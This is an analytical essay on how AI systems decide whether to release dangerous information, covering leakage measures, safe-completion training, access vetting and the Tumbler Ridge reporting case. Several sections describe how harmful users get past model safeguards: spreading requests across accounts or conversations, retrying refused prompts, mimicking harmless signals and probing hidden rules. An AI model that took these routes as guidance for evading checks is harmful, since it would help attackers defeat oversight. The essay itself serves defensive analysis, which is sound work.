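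Dividing the item also means the agent needs stronger evidence before releasing the rest. The whole item was worth releasing once the odds of harmful intent fell below 1 to 99, but the fourth piece requires odds below 1 to 384, because it carries nearly all of the harm and only a quarter of the benefit. Three clean looks bring the odds to 1 to 392, which is barely enough. Releasing the fourth piece at that point adds only about 26 units over 10,000 requesters, so it isn't worth doing if the looks take much effort. The outside check of a person's role is strong enough to be useful here, since giving the fourth piece to everyone who passes it adds 1,245 units.

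An agent can track cumulative leakage only if it can recognize the requester. If one person uses several accounts, or several people pool their answers, an agent that keeps a separate record for each account will release the whole set. It can avoid this by choosing one piece in advance and withholding it from everyone, which is worth the same 0.675 per requester in this example and requires no memory. This works less well when people need different pieces. If each harmless person needs only one of the four pieces, and their needs are evenly spread, the agent turns away a quarter of them, whereas an agent with a reliable memory could help them all.

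Liam Youens also bought four pieces of information, but the workplace address was dangerous by itself. Docusearch could have recognized that danger without considering his purchases together. Keeping track of them would mainly have raised its estimate of p.

### When the last piece is available elsewhere

Suppose a requester can easily find the fourth piece on a public website. Releasing it then adds almost no harm and almost no benefit. But the other three pieces become more dangerous, because a harmful requester now needs only those three to complete the set. The third piece the agent releases therefore adds 96 to the harm instead of 1.

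The agent should therefore stop after two pieces, which are worth 0.45. If it remembers its own releases but overlooks the website, it will release the third piece and lose 1.225 on average. This is worse than the loss from releasing all four pieces when none was public, because the agent gives harmless requesters only three quarters of the benefit and the harm is almost the same.

Some harmful requesters may not find the website. If a share f of them would, the third piece adds an expected harm of 1 + 95f, and its value at p = 2% is

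0.98 × 0.25 − 0.02 × (1 + 95f).

This is positive only if f is below about 12%, so the agent should withhold the third piece even if seven out of eight harmful requesters would never find the fourth.

If the agent learns about the website only after it has released three pieces, it can't repair the mistake by withholding the fourth.

### Measuring what a requester has learned

In the example, the harm from each piece is simply given. A real agent may find it easier to estimate how much a requester has learned. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure for this. They start from a question that a harmful person wants to answer. Let x be the requester's confidence in the right answer before talking to the agent, and y their confidence afterwards. Then

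leakage = y × ln(y/x).

The logarithm measures the relative increase in confidence, and multiplying by y gives more weight to requesters who end up nearly certain. Going from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The second is so much lower because someone 0.9% sure of an answer can hardly act on it.

A four-digit door code shows how this adds up. A stranger who knows nothing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

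| Digits revealed | Confidence in the right code | Leakage so far | Added by this digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Two | 1% | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Three | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Four | 100% | 9.21 | 8.52 |

The digits are all the same size, but the last one accounts for more than 90% of the leakage. Similarly, the last of the four harms in the earlier example (1, 1, 1 and 96) makes up most of the total.

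Glukhov and colleagues applied the measure to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They compared the probability a model gave the right answer before and after it queried a second model protected by safety filters. That probability rose even though the filters had passed every response, so checking responses individually does not limit what they reveal in combination.

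### A limit on total leakage and its cost

Glukhov and colleagues propose a guarantee they call information censorship. An agent satisfies it if the expected leakage over k answers is at most some limit ε, whichever k questions the requester asks and whichever starting beliefs the requester holds from a specified set. The leakage is an expected value because the agent may choose its answers partly at random. Only confidence in dangerous answers counts as leakage, so a requester can become completely sure of something false without adding to it.

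An agent often can't see what someone asked in a separate conversation, so it is useful to know what a limit on each single answer implies for the total. If each answer has an expected leakage of at most ε, Glukhov and colleagues show that

total leakage over k answers ≤ kε + a term for dependence between the answers.

The extra term disappears if the answers are deterministic, or if they are independent of each other given the requester's starting beliefs. In either case, the limits are added together.

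The calculated leakage depends heavily on which starting beliefs the agent considers. For someone who already has three digits of the door code, the last digit has a leakage of ln 10, or about 2.30. Four times that is 9.21, the total in the table. For someone who starts with nothing, one digit has a leakage of only 0.0023, and four times that is 0.0092, a thousandth of the true total. An agent that considers only people who start with nothing when setting its limit repeats the error of judging every piece as if it were the first.

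If the agent allows more answers, each must reveal less. If total leakage may not exceed 1 and the agent expects up to 100 answers, each can leak 0.01, which is enough to raise someone's confidence from 10% to about 11%.

The approach resembles differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people. Organizations used to protect personal data by removing names, until researchers showed that combining the remaining details could identify people. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise so that no one person's data greatly influences the published result. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in AI safety, from checking individual answers to limiting what people can infer from all the answers together.

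The limit also makes the agent less useful to harmless users. Glukhov and colleagues measure usefulness as the information a harmless user gains, and prove that it can't exceed the sum of ε and two other quantities. The first is how uncertain someone who knew the dangerous answer would still be about the useful one. The second is how much the reply increases confidence in harmless answers to the dangerous question. The bound uses whichever dangerous question and starting belief make this sum smallest.

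If the useful knowledge is unrelated to the dangerous knowledge, the bound still allows a user to learn a lot. But if a locked-out tenant wants the same door code as a burglar, both extra quantities are zero, and the tenant can learn no more than ε. Security professionals who ask the same questions as attackers face the same restriction. Better engineering can't remove it, because the theorem covers every mechanism that satisfies the limit.

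The limit doesn't depend on p either, so it is the same for a tenant who has shown a lease as for a stranger. An agent with good evidence about intent could give verified people a larger ε. The agent would still need to estimate H, because the codes for a bicycle lock and a bank vault both have a leakage of 9.21. It would also need a list of dangerous questions and a realistic set of starting beliefs, which are much harder to write down for a general chatbot than for a door.

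### Training a model to give partial answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training is a less formal approach that teaches a model to give the safe parts of an answer. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with training a model only to comply or refuse, using two requests for the same electrical specifications for igniting a fireworks material remotely. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered one request in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Given the request that o3 had answered, GPT-5, which was trained with safe-completions, withheld the numbers but offered relevant safety standards, a checklist of questions for a supplier, and a circuit template without values.

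The training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates examples that answer harmless requests in full, give general guidance without working detail when the policy restricts the content, and refuse with a reason and an alternative when even partial help would be unsafe. The second stage is reinforcement learning, where each answer's reward is its helpfulness score h multiplied by its safety score s, both between 0 and 1. An answer can score well on h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer.

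OpenAI also changed its policy to define safety by whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, rather than by whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, for example, the model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but not in detail.

The reward differs from expected value because it can't fall below zero. A borderline violation gets an intermediate safety score and a clear one gets zero, so a disastrous answer earns roughly the same as a useless one, whereas the release table values them at −99 and 0. This matters when a model is unsure whether an answer breaks the policy. If a complete answer has h = 1 and a safe partial one has h = 0.75, the complete answer earns more on average whenever the chance of a clear violation is below 25%. That threshold is far too high for a piece that would add harm of 96, unless the policy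 also prohibits much less harmful content.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, collecting four answers to each prompt from every model. An automated grader sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (unclear intent). It also labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison between the two matched models, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues suggest these extra failures were probably less severe.

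The differences were larger between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking:

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that human reviewers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found this model more helpful | 32% | 56% |
| Unsafe biology answers with moderate or high potential harm | 42.7% | 14.7% |

These two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to safe-completion training. On the 620 biology prompts used for the last row, the models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

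The last row, which covers only unsafe answers, is especially relevant to irreversible disclosure because it shows that GPT-5's mistakes tended to give away less. Human reviewers saw a similar change in the controlled comparison, where safe-completion training cut the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third. A model that aims for a general answer and says slightly too much will usually do less damage than one that wrongly decides to comply in full.

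OpenAI still uses this approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe completions, including tests with users under 18 and with agents that carry out tasks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at safely completing unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, which brings p back into a method designed to depend mainly on the content of the answer. Other researchers are also working on alternatives to bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that keeps refusals but makes them more explanatory and constructive.

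Behavior that comes from training can change between versions of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity test of an early variant with its external biology filters turned off. The variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with all their production safeguards had refused throughout.

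The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe depends on the prompt and the final answer, so it doesn't account for what the same person has learned in other conversations. A model could give a suitably general answer every time and still release all the pieces across several conversations. GPT-6 Astra may do better within a single conversation, since OpenAI reports improvements in high-severity cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

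### Selling information a little at a time

Economists have studied gradual release for a different reason. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) consider a firm that might hire someone for a project but doesn't know whether she is competent. She can prove that she is, but the proof is the information she wants to sell. The firm has no reason to pay once it has seen the proof, which economists call a hold-up problem. But if she shows nothing, the firm has little reason to believe her.

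"Selling Information", by Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz, considers a seller who can prove the value of her information only by disclosing it, after which the firm she is selling to has no reason to pay. In the paper's example, she gives some of the information away at the start and then sells the rest "in dribs and drabs". The free part makes the firm more confident that the rest is worth buying. Selling the rest in parts limits what either side can lose. If she sells it in ten equal parts, each for a separate payment, a firm that stops paying can take at most one part for free. The firm also has a reason to keep paying as long as it still wants the later parts.

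She still captures only part of the information's value. A trusted third party would let her capture as much of it as possible. Hörner and Skrzypacz call this party a mediator in an earlier version of the paper.

An agent that doubts a requester's intent can't copy the seller's strategy directly, because the seller releases evidence to inform an uncertain buyer, while here the agent releasing the information is the uncertain one. The agent can learn about intent only from how the requester reacts to each piece, and only if harmful and harmless requesters react differently. If they react alike, dividing the item into smaller pieces only delays the release.

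Sellers want buyers to come back for more, but to an agent, a request for another piece can be evidence of harmful intent. Youens, for example, was a repeat customer of Docusearch. Suppose that, after receiving three pieces in the running example, 90% of harmful requesters ask for the fourth but only 30% of harmless ones do, because most harmless people already have enough. Asking for the fourth piece then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises p from 2% to 5.8%. Releasing it to those who ask would lose about 5.3 units each time, on average. Willingness to pay may be no more reassuring, since a stalker might value an address more than an old friend would.

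The seller intends to sell all of her evidence and only cares about being paid, while an agent may never release the piece that completes a dangerous set. The agent should start with pieces that are useful to harmless people and add little harm, even if a seller would choose a more impressive free sample. Raising the stakes gradually can sometimes show a partner's type, but only if harmful partners reveal themselves before the stakes become large.

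### Announcing a weakness without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't pose an immediate threat to the public. They also said that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They didn't name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

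A public statement reaches everyone, including people with harmful intent, and the companies could not judge readers individually. Their decision depended on how much each piece of information would help defenders compared with attackers. Defenders who learn that a weakness exists have a reason to replace vulnerable systems early, and they can switch to the new standards without knowing how an attack works. Attackers gain much less from learning about the weakness if they don't know how to exploit it.

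The leakage measure shows the difference. If an attacker was 10% sure that such a weakness existed and is now certain, the leakage on that question is ln 10, or 2.30. If the attacker instead has 1,000 equally likely lines of attack, exactly one of which works, and the statement rules out half of them, their confidence in the right one rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a leakage of about 0.001. These numbers are invented. An attacker who knows that a search can succeed may also search harder. Excluding the post-quantum standards also narrows the search a little, but defenders need to know which systems are safe to move to.

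The US government received more information, and earlier. The companies reported the weaknesses to it promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, three days before the companies' own statement. This reduced the additional harm from the statement, because attackers could already have read the announcement.

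The companies faced a version of the seller's problem, though they wanted people to act rather than pay. They could not prove publicly that the weaknesses were real without revealing how to exploit them. The government's announcement helped because it came from a third party that had received their reports. The companies also supported their claims with an expensive commitment. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they had brought forward the upgrade of their own systems, which had been several years away. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner.

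If the companies keep the method secret, they can still publish it later, when it may do less harm because fewer systems use the vulnerable cryptography. But secrecy protects those systems only until someone else finds the weaknesses, and the statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". If another group finds a working attack first, defenders will have only the protections they have already put in place.

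## When the other party knows the rule

The likelihood ratios in the running example describe requesters who don't know what the agent is looking for. Suppose harmful requesters learn that refusing to give a purpose counts against them, and now refuse only as often as harmless requesters do, 20% of the time. The ratio becomes 0.2/0.2 = 1 when a requester refuses and 0.8/0.8 = 1 when they give a purpose. So p stays at 2%, and no number of questions can bring it below the threshold.

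An agent that keeps using its old rule does worse than one that never asks. Of 10,000 requesters, it now clears 6,272 harmless people and 128 harmful ones, up from 32, after two clean looks. It loses 6,400 units instead of gaining 3,104, before subtracting anything for the questions. The SPRT fails in the same way. With error limits of 5% and 1%, it should clear about 1% of harmful requesters, but it clears about 97% of those who mimic harmless people, because it clears that share of harmless people.

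Harmful requesters don't have to mimic harmless ones perfectly. Once they show the sign less than about 44% of the time, releasing after two clean looks loses value on average. But if they always give a purpose, and the agent knows this, then giving one has a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and slightly raises p, so the best disguise includes occasionally refusing to give one.

### Pooling and separating

Economists call it pooling when different types of people behave alike, so an observer can't tell them apart. Separating means each type behaves differently, which reveals who is who. Pooling can also be partial, as when only some harmful requesters mimic legitimate ones.

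When everyone pools, the agent can use only the base rate of harmful people. At 2%, it should refuse everybody, so the mimics get nothing and the 9,800 harmless people in every 10,000 lose the benefit. If the base rate were 0.5%, the agent should release to everybody, including the 50 harmful people in every 10,000.

A signal separates the two types if harmless requesters lose less by producing it than they gain from the information, and harmful requesters lose more than they gain. This depends on the harmful requester's own gain, not on H. For example, a thief might gain 5 from information that causes 99 in harm. Losing 6 to fake the signal would deter the thief, but it would not deter someone who values revenge above everything else.

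Honest people may also do more than necessary to prove themselves. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, mention the standard model of education as a signal to employers, in which able workers can get more schooling than they need to distinguish themselves. Similarly, a company that checks requesters could demand more paperwork than it needs to keep impostors out.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

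A credential that an outside body confirms is much harder to fake than a free-text statement of purpose, which takes almost no effort. The role check from the running example therefore still lowers p from 2% to 0.11% after the agent publishes the rule, as long as the share of harmful requesters who can pass the check stays at 5%.

That share may well rise, because harmful people can learn from the published rule which credential to steal, buy or borrow. If 20% of them can pass, the gain over 10,000 requesters falls from 7,830 units to 4,860, and at about 45% the gain disappears. The share is likely to be higher for more valuable information, since more people will think forgery is worth the effort.

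The credential also makes people without it look worse. Of the 10,000 requesters, 980 harmless people and 190 harmful ones fail the check, so p for this group is 16%. Most of them are harmless, but each would need five clean looks that harmful people can't fake to get below the threshold.

Another approach is for the agent to choose evidence that the requester controls less. Budkuley and Choudhari (2026), in *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, point out that most research on detecting changes, the field that produced the CUSUM, assumes that nobody designs the signals. They model a deceiver who does. In their example, a hedge fund makes its financial data ambiguous to hide an asset's failure for as long as possible, while a rating agency tries to detect it. The agency can pay for a forensic audit at any stage, and Budkuley and Choudhari show that this option lowers the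 maximum the deceiver can gain.

However, the model rules out perfect mimicry, because it assumes that signals from before and after the failure always differ somewhat, whichever check the agency uses. The deceiver also commits to a way of producing signals, and the agency plans its best response. An agent that publishes its rule instead commits first, and the requester gets to respond.

### Starting with small stakes

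If the agent can't recognize harmful people in advance, it can try giving them a small opportunity to reveal themselves. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 1999, published in a journal in 2002) studies two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the best outcomes, the stakes generally start small and grow. Trustworthy partners can then cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, because a low enough starting level limits the loss from an early betrayal. In the running example, releasing immediately at 1% of the full stakes loses 0.01 on average instead of 1.0.

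Hua and Watson's version is easier to apply to disclosure because only one party's intent is uncertain. In each round the trusting party picks a level of stakes α between 0 and 1. If the other party cooperates, both gain α and the relationship continues. If the other party betrays, the betrayer gains αx, the trusting party loses αc, and the relationship ends. Each party values a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, where δ is below 1. Cooperating forever at full stakes is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, that is 10, so someone whose x is below 10 can be a lasting partner, while someone whose x is 20 will betray eventually.

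The trusting party wants the betrayal to come early, when α is small. Let α′ be the stakes in the next round. A bad partner betrays now instead of waiting one round if

αx ≥ α + δα′x.

The left side is the gain from betraying now. The right side is the gain from cooperating once and betraying at the next round's stakes. Rearranging gives a limit on how fast the stakes can grow:

α′/α ≤ (1 − 1/x)/δ.

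With x = 20 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.95/0.9, so the stakes can grow by about 5.6% per round. If they grow any faster, the bad partner cooperates and waits. Hua and Watson use the case of exact equality, where the partner is indifferent, to work out how the stakes rise.

Watson's two papers differ on how quickly the types separate. In *Starting Small and Commitment* they separate quickly, and Hua and Watson's examples show why this requires commitment. If the stakes rise slowly enough on a fixed schedule, every bad partner may prefer to betray in the first round. But a trusting party who is not betrayed in that round then knows that the partner is good, and has every reason to skip ahead to full stakes. A bad partner who expects the skip will behave well in the first round. Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) allows partners to revise their plans and requires a plan that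 they would not want to revise, which rules out quick separation.

An agent that recalculates p after each message and releases as soon as p looks good is skipping ahead. To get quick separation, it would need to keep to a schedule even after becoming confident. The trusting party should also want quick separation when the harm is large. Hua and Watson find that if betrayal harms the trusting party more than it benefits any betrayer, the trusting party's preferred plan makes all bad partners betray in the first round.

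People seem to start with small stakes. Hua and Watson cite three laboratory studies. In one, subjects who could choose the stakes in a two-period prisoner's dilemma started small to achieve cooperation. In another, gradual increases in a group task were associated with more cooperation. In the third, subjects who knew very little about each other could build trust if they had the option of raising the stakes gradually. A research summary on Grantome, a grants database, gives the example of arms reduction treaties, which countries usually agree to in phases because if one side cheated on a huge agreement, the result would be disastrous for the side that complied.

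### A harmful party that can wait

These results depend on the bad partner's impatience. A harmful requester probably gains little from using information as promised, so the growth limit becomes roughly 1/δ. The table shows how this limit affects raising the stakes from 1% to 100%.

| Value of the prize after one round's delay (δ) | Fastest safe growth per round | Rounds to reach full stakes |
|---|---|---|
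| 50% | 100% | 7 |
| 90% | 11% | 44 |
| 99% | 1% | 459 |
| 100% | 0% | never |

If the harmful party loses nothing by waiting, any increase in the stakes gives it a reason to wait, so starting small reveals nothing about its intent. The agent then learns that intent only when it discloses the most valuable information, which it can't take back.

The problem is even harder when an item is disclosed in pieces. In the earlier example, the first three pieces added harm of 1 each and the fourth added 96. If a harmful requester's gain is proportional to the harm, and the agent will stop after any misuse it sees, the requester will wait for the fourth piece before misusing the third, unless one round's delay would destroy about 99% of the fourth piece's value.

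The agent also has to see the betrayal, which a broker like Docusearch rarely can. And the betrayal has to end the relationship, which it doesn't if the requester can return under another name. The user in the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, had a second ChatGPT account. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray in which people can leave a partner and start again with a stranger who doesn't know their past. Starting every relationship with low stakes then penalizes people who leave, but it also penalizes honest newcomers.

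Starting small is therefore a poor way to decide whether to release a single dangerous item. It works better for ongoing access, where the agent can watch each use and close the account. A harmful user also has more reason to act early in that case, because they gain something from every misuse.

### Good behavior as an investment

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so a person benefits from building a reputation by regularly supplying accurate information or useful services. An enemy has the same reason as a friend to do this, until the gain from betrayal exceeds the value of being trusted for longer. In one of Sobel's models, as Hua and Watson describe it, one player chooses the size of a loan and the other, who may be a friend or an enemy, invests or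 defaults. The loans grow gradually. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how intelligence services manage secret sources, summarize the usual pattern as early trust-building followed by exploitation.

An agent should learn less from a clean record when the requester knows the rule. Suppose a harmful requester wants one particular item and knows that misusing anything else will end their access. They will use everything else harmlessly, just as a harmless person would, so each harmless use has a likelihood ratio of 1. After ten harmless uses, p is still 2%. An agent that halved the odds after each use would put p at 0.002%, release the item, and lose 1.0 on average.

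A requester's record is better evidence of good intent if it includes real temptations. If half of all harmful requesters would have misused a particular item, and the agent can see that this requester didn't, the odds of harmful intent halve. If none of them would have misused it, the odds stay the same. A hundred uneventful requests for public information are therefore weaker evidence of good intent than one request for something dangerous that the requester demonstrably used well.

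The CUSUM's reset limits how much a requester's past good behavior can offset later warning signs, but the CUSUM can't raise an alarm without those signs. Someone who behaves perfectly until the one request that matters may never show any.

### Keeping the rule secret or random

Harmful requesters can mimic harmless ones only if they know or can guess what the agent looks for. This is the main argument for keeping the rule secret, and it has some force. In the running example, releasing after two clean looks remains worthwhile as long as fewer than about a third of harmful requesters know about the sign.

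The agent seldom knows what share of requesters know the rule. People can discover a rule by sending variations of a request and seeing which ones succeed, and they can tell others. Someone who successfully mimics a harmless requester gives the same signals as one, so the signals don't show that the rule has leaked. Secrecy also makes outside review harder and hurts honest requesters, who can't tell which evidence would help them or contest a mistaken refusal. Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. The equivalent here is to publish which credentials the agent accepts and rely on their being hard to obtain.

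Some secrecy does less harm. For example, an agent can publish the kinds of evidence it accepts but hide the exact level at which its monitoring raises an alarm. Honest people can then still prepare, although a patient attacker may find the level by testing.

Random checks can work even if everyone knows about them. Suppose the agent has ten questions of equal strength, and a harmful requester can prepare convincing answers to only three. Prepared answers show the warning sign 20% of the time and unprepared ones 60%. If the agent always asks the same two questions, harmful requesters will prepare for those, and 64% of them will give two clean answers, meaning answers without the warning sign. Releasing after two clean answers then loses 0.64 per requester. If the agent instead draws two of the ten questions at random, only about 27% of harmful requesters give two clean answers, and the same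 rule gains about 0.10. The advantage disappears if harmful requesters can prepare for all ten.

Randomizing the final decision is much less useful, because a harmful requester needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The agent can prevent this by making one random draw for each person and keeping the result, but it then needs to recognize the person across accounts. Language models are vulnerable to repeated attempts in practice, since they may answer a request that they refused a moment earlier.

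### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies increasingly use credentials to decide who gets their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) introduced two versions of one model. Fable was available to everyone, but its safeguards passed requests on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification program for their field.

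According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's publicly available models block most cybersecurity work because attackers can use the same capabilities as defenders. In the release table's terms, the request alone leaves p too high for such a large H, so Anthropic looks for evidence about the person asking. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the program's three tiers.

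| Tier | Work it allows | Who can qualify | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, confirming weaknesses | Security teams, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, individual researchers with a record of reporting weaknesses | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorized break-in tests and simulated attacks | Companies' and governments' own attack-testing teams, and testing firms, but not individuals | Possibly a few weeks |
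| Specialized Access | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | A limited group of verified organizations | Each applicant, together with the US government |

Sebastian van de Meer, a German security blogger, went through an earlier version of the process in September. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) lists a government photo ID, a form about the intended use, and publicly checkable evidence, which in this case included the blog and public profiles. Anthropic's safeguards team then reviewed the application. The Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts physical passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards, but not student IDs or employee badges, and may ask for a live selfie.

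An identity check alone is weak evidence about intent. Liam Youens gave Docusearch his name and address, so he might well have passed one. The check mainly makes a person easier to recognize, which helps keep them out once they have been excluded. A public record of responsibly reporting weaknesses for years is stronger evidence because it is hard to fake, though a patient enemy in Sobel's sense could build one.

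Besides vetting customers, Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain data to monitor for misuse. Red Team participants may test only systems they have permission to assess, and ransomware deployment stays blocked for them. Organizations that qualify for Red Team Access get Defense Access while they wait, which resembles starting small. Monitoring also gives Anthropic some of the visibility that Watson's argument requires, but only into activity on its platform. Closing an account doesn't remove a working attack that the customer has already copied.

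OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has a similar structure. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported the addition of two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026. According to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026), Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware, and Red covers simulated attacks. In November the company released a specialized model to a select group of approved Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable weaknesses while staying within the scope researchers set.

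Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of these were previously unknown. Someone has to find such weaknesses before anyone can repair them, but an attacker could use the same list to take over servers. The software directory TrustList lists further requirements for Red organizations, including multi-factor authentication. This addresses a different risk from the initial vetting, since a harmful person who steals an account gains someone else's credentials.

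### What vetting costs people without credentials

People without program access lose a lot of legitimate help. In a test that Pogorelec describes, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without program access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The operations were simulated attacks, so many of the blocks were probably intended, but a researcher studying such attacks would face the same blocks.

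The safeguards also interrupted Van de Meer's session, although it had no offensive purpose, and earlier work on a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. A weaker model took over. Van de Meer nevertheless supports the restrictions and would have worried more if there were none. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes the many people who never ask about security, so the figure for security researchers could be far higher.

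O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting favors companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts over the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on. This is only partly true of the lower tiers. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to open-source maintainers, van de Meer paid nothing to apply, and OpenAI is extending early testing of GPT-6 Astra for defensive work to more individual researchers. The objection is stronger for the upper tiers, since Anthropic excludes individuals from Red Team Access. Newcomers such as students are also at a disadvantage everywhere because they have no record of reported weaknesses to show.

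The likelihood ratio doesn't capture the loss from turning away harmless requesters. Suppose a stricter credential is available to 20% of harmless requesters and 1% of harmful ones. Passing it lowers p to 0.10%, slightly below the 0.11% for the role check. But over 10,000 requesters, the stricter credential gains only 1,762 units, compared with 7,830 for the role check, because it turns away 7,840 harmless people.

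O'Shei accepts that restricted access gives defenders a useful head start, but expects it to last only until equivalent models are widely available. Maintainers who couldn't get access earlier will then face attackers who have such models, without having had the chance to look for weaknesses first.

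## Reporting a person to the authorities

A company that refuses someone information or closes their account may have seen signs that they plan to hurt somebody, and it then has to decide whether to tell the police. Like anyone else, it should report the person when p, the probability that they plan to hurt somebody, is above C/(C + S), where C is the harm a wrongful report does and S is the harm a justified one prevents. For a company with millions of users, p is usually low even after a careful review.

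### The Tumbler Ridge account

According to O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 to Canada's AI minister, an automated system detected the account that OpenAI closed in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. They saw no imminent plan and chose only to close the account. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* cites a newspaper report that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts.

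On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the ban public later that month. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it found her second account only after her name was public. It then gave that account to the police.

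O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account today because it has since made its criteria more flexible. It made the change with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot.

### What the lawsuits allege and what OpenAI denies

Families of victims had filed seven lawsuits in the Northern District of California by September 2026, when school staff and students began filing another 30. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province also sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman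 Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

British Columbia's central allegation is that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. It relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Plaintiffs in other suits allege that the global affairs team blocked the recommendation. OpenAI denies those claims, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

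Staff who agree on p can still disagree about whether to report someone if they weigh C and S differently, so a disagreement would not by itself show bad faith. The allegation would be more serious if leaders had counted damage to the company's image as part of C, since that is not a harm to the person reported.

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argues that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It accuses the plaintiffs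 of quoting the conversations selectively.

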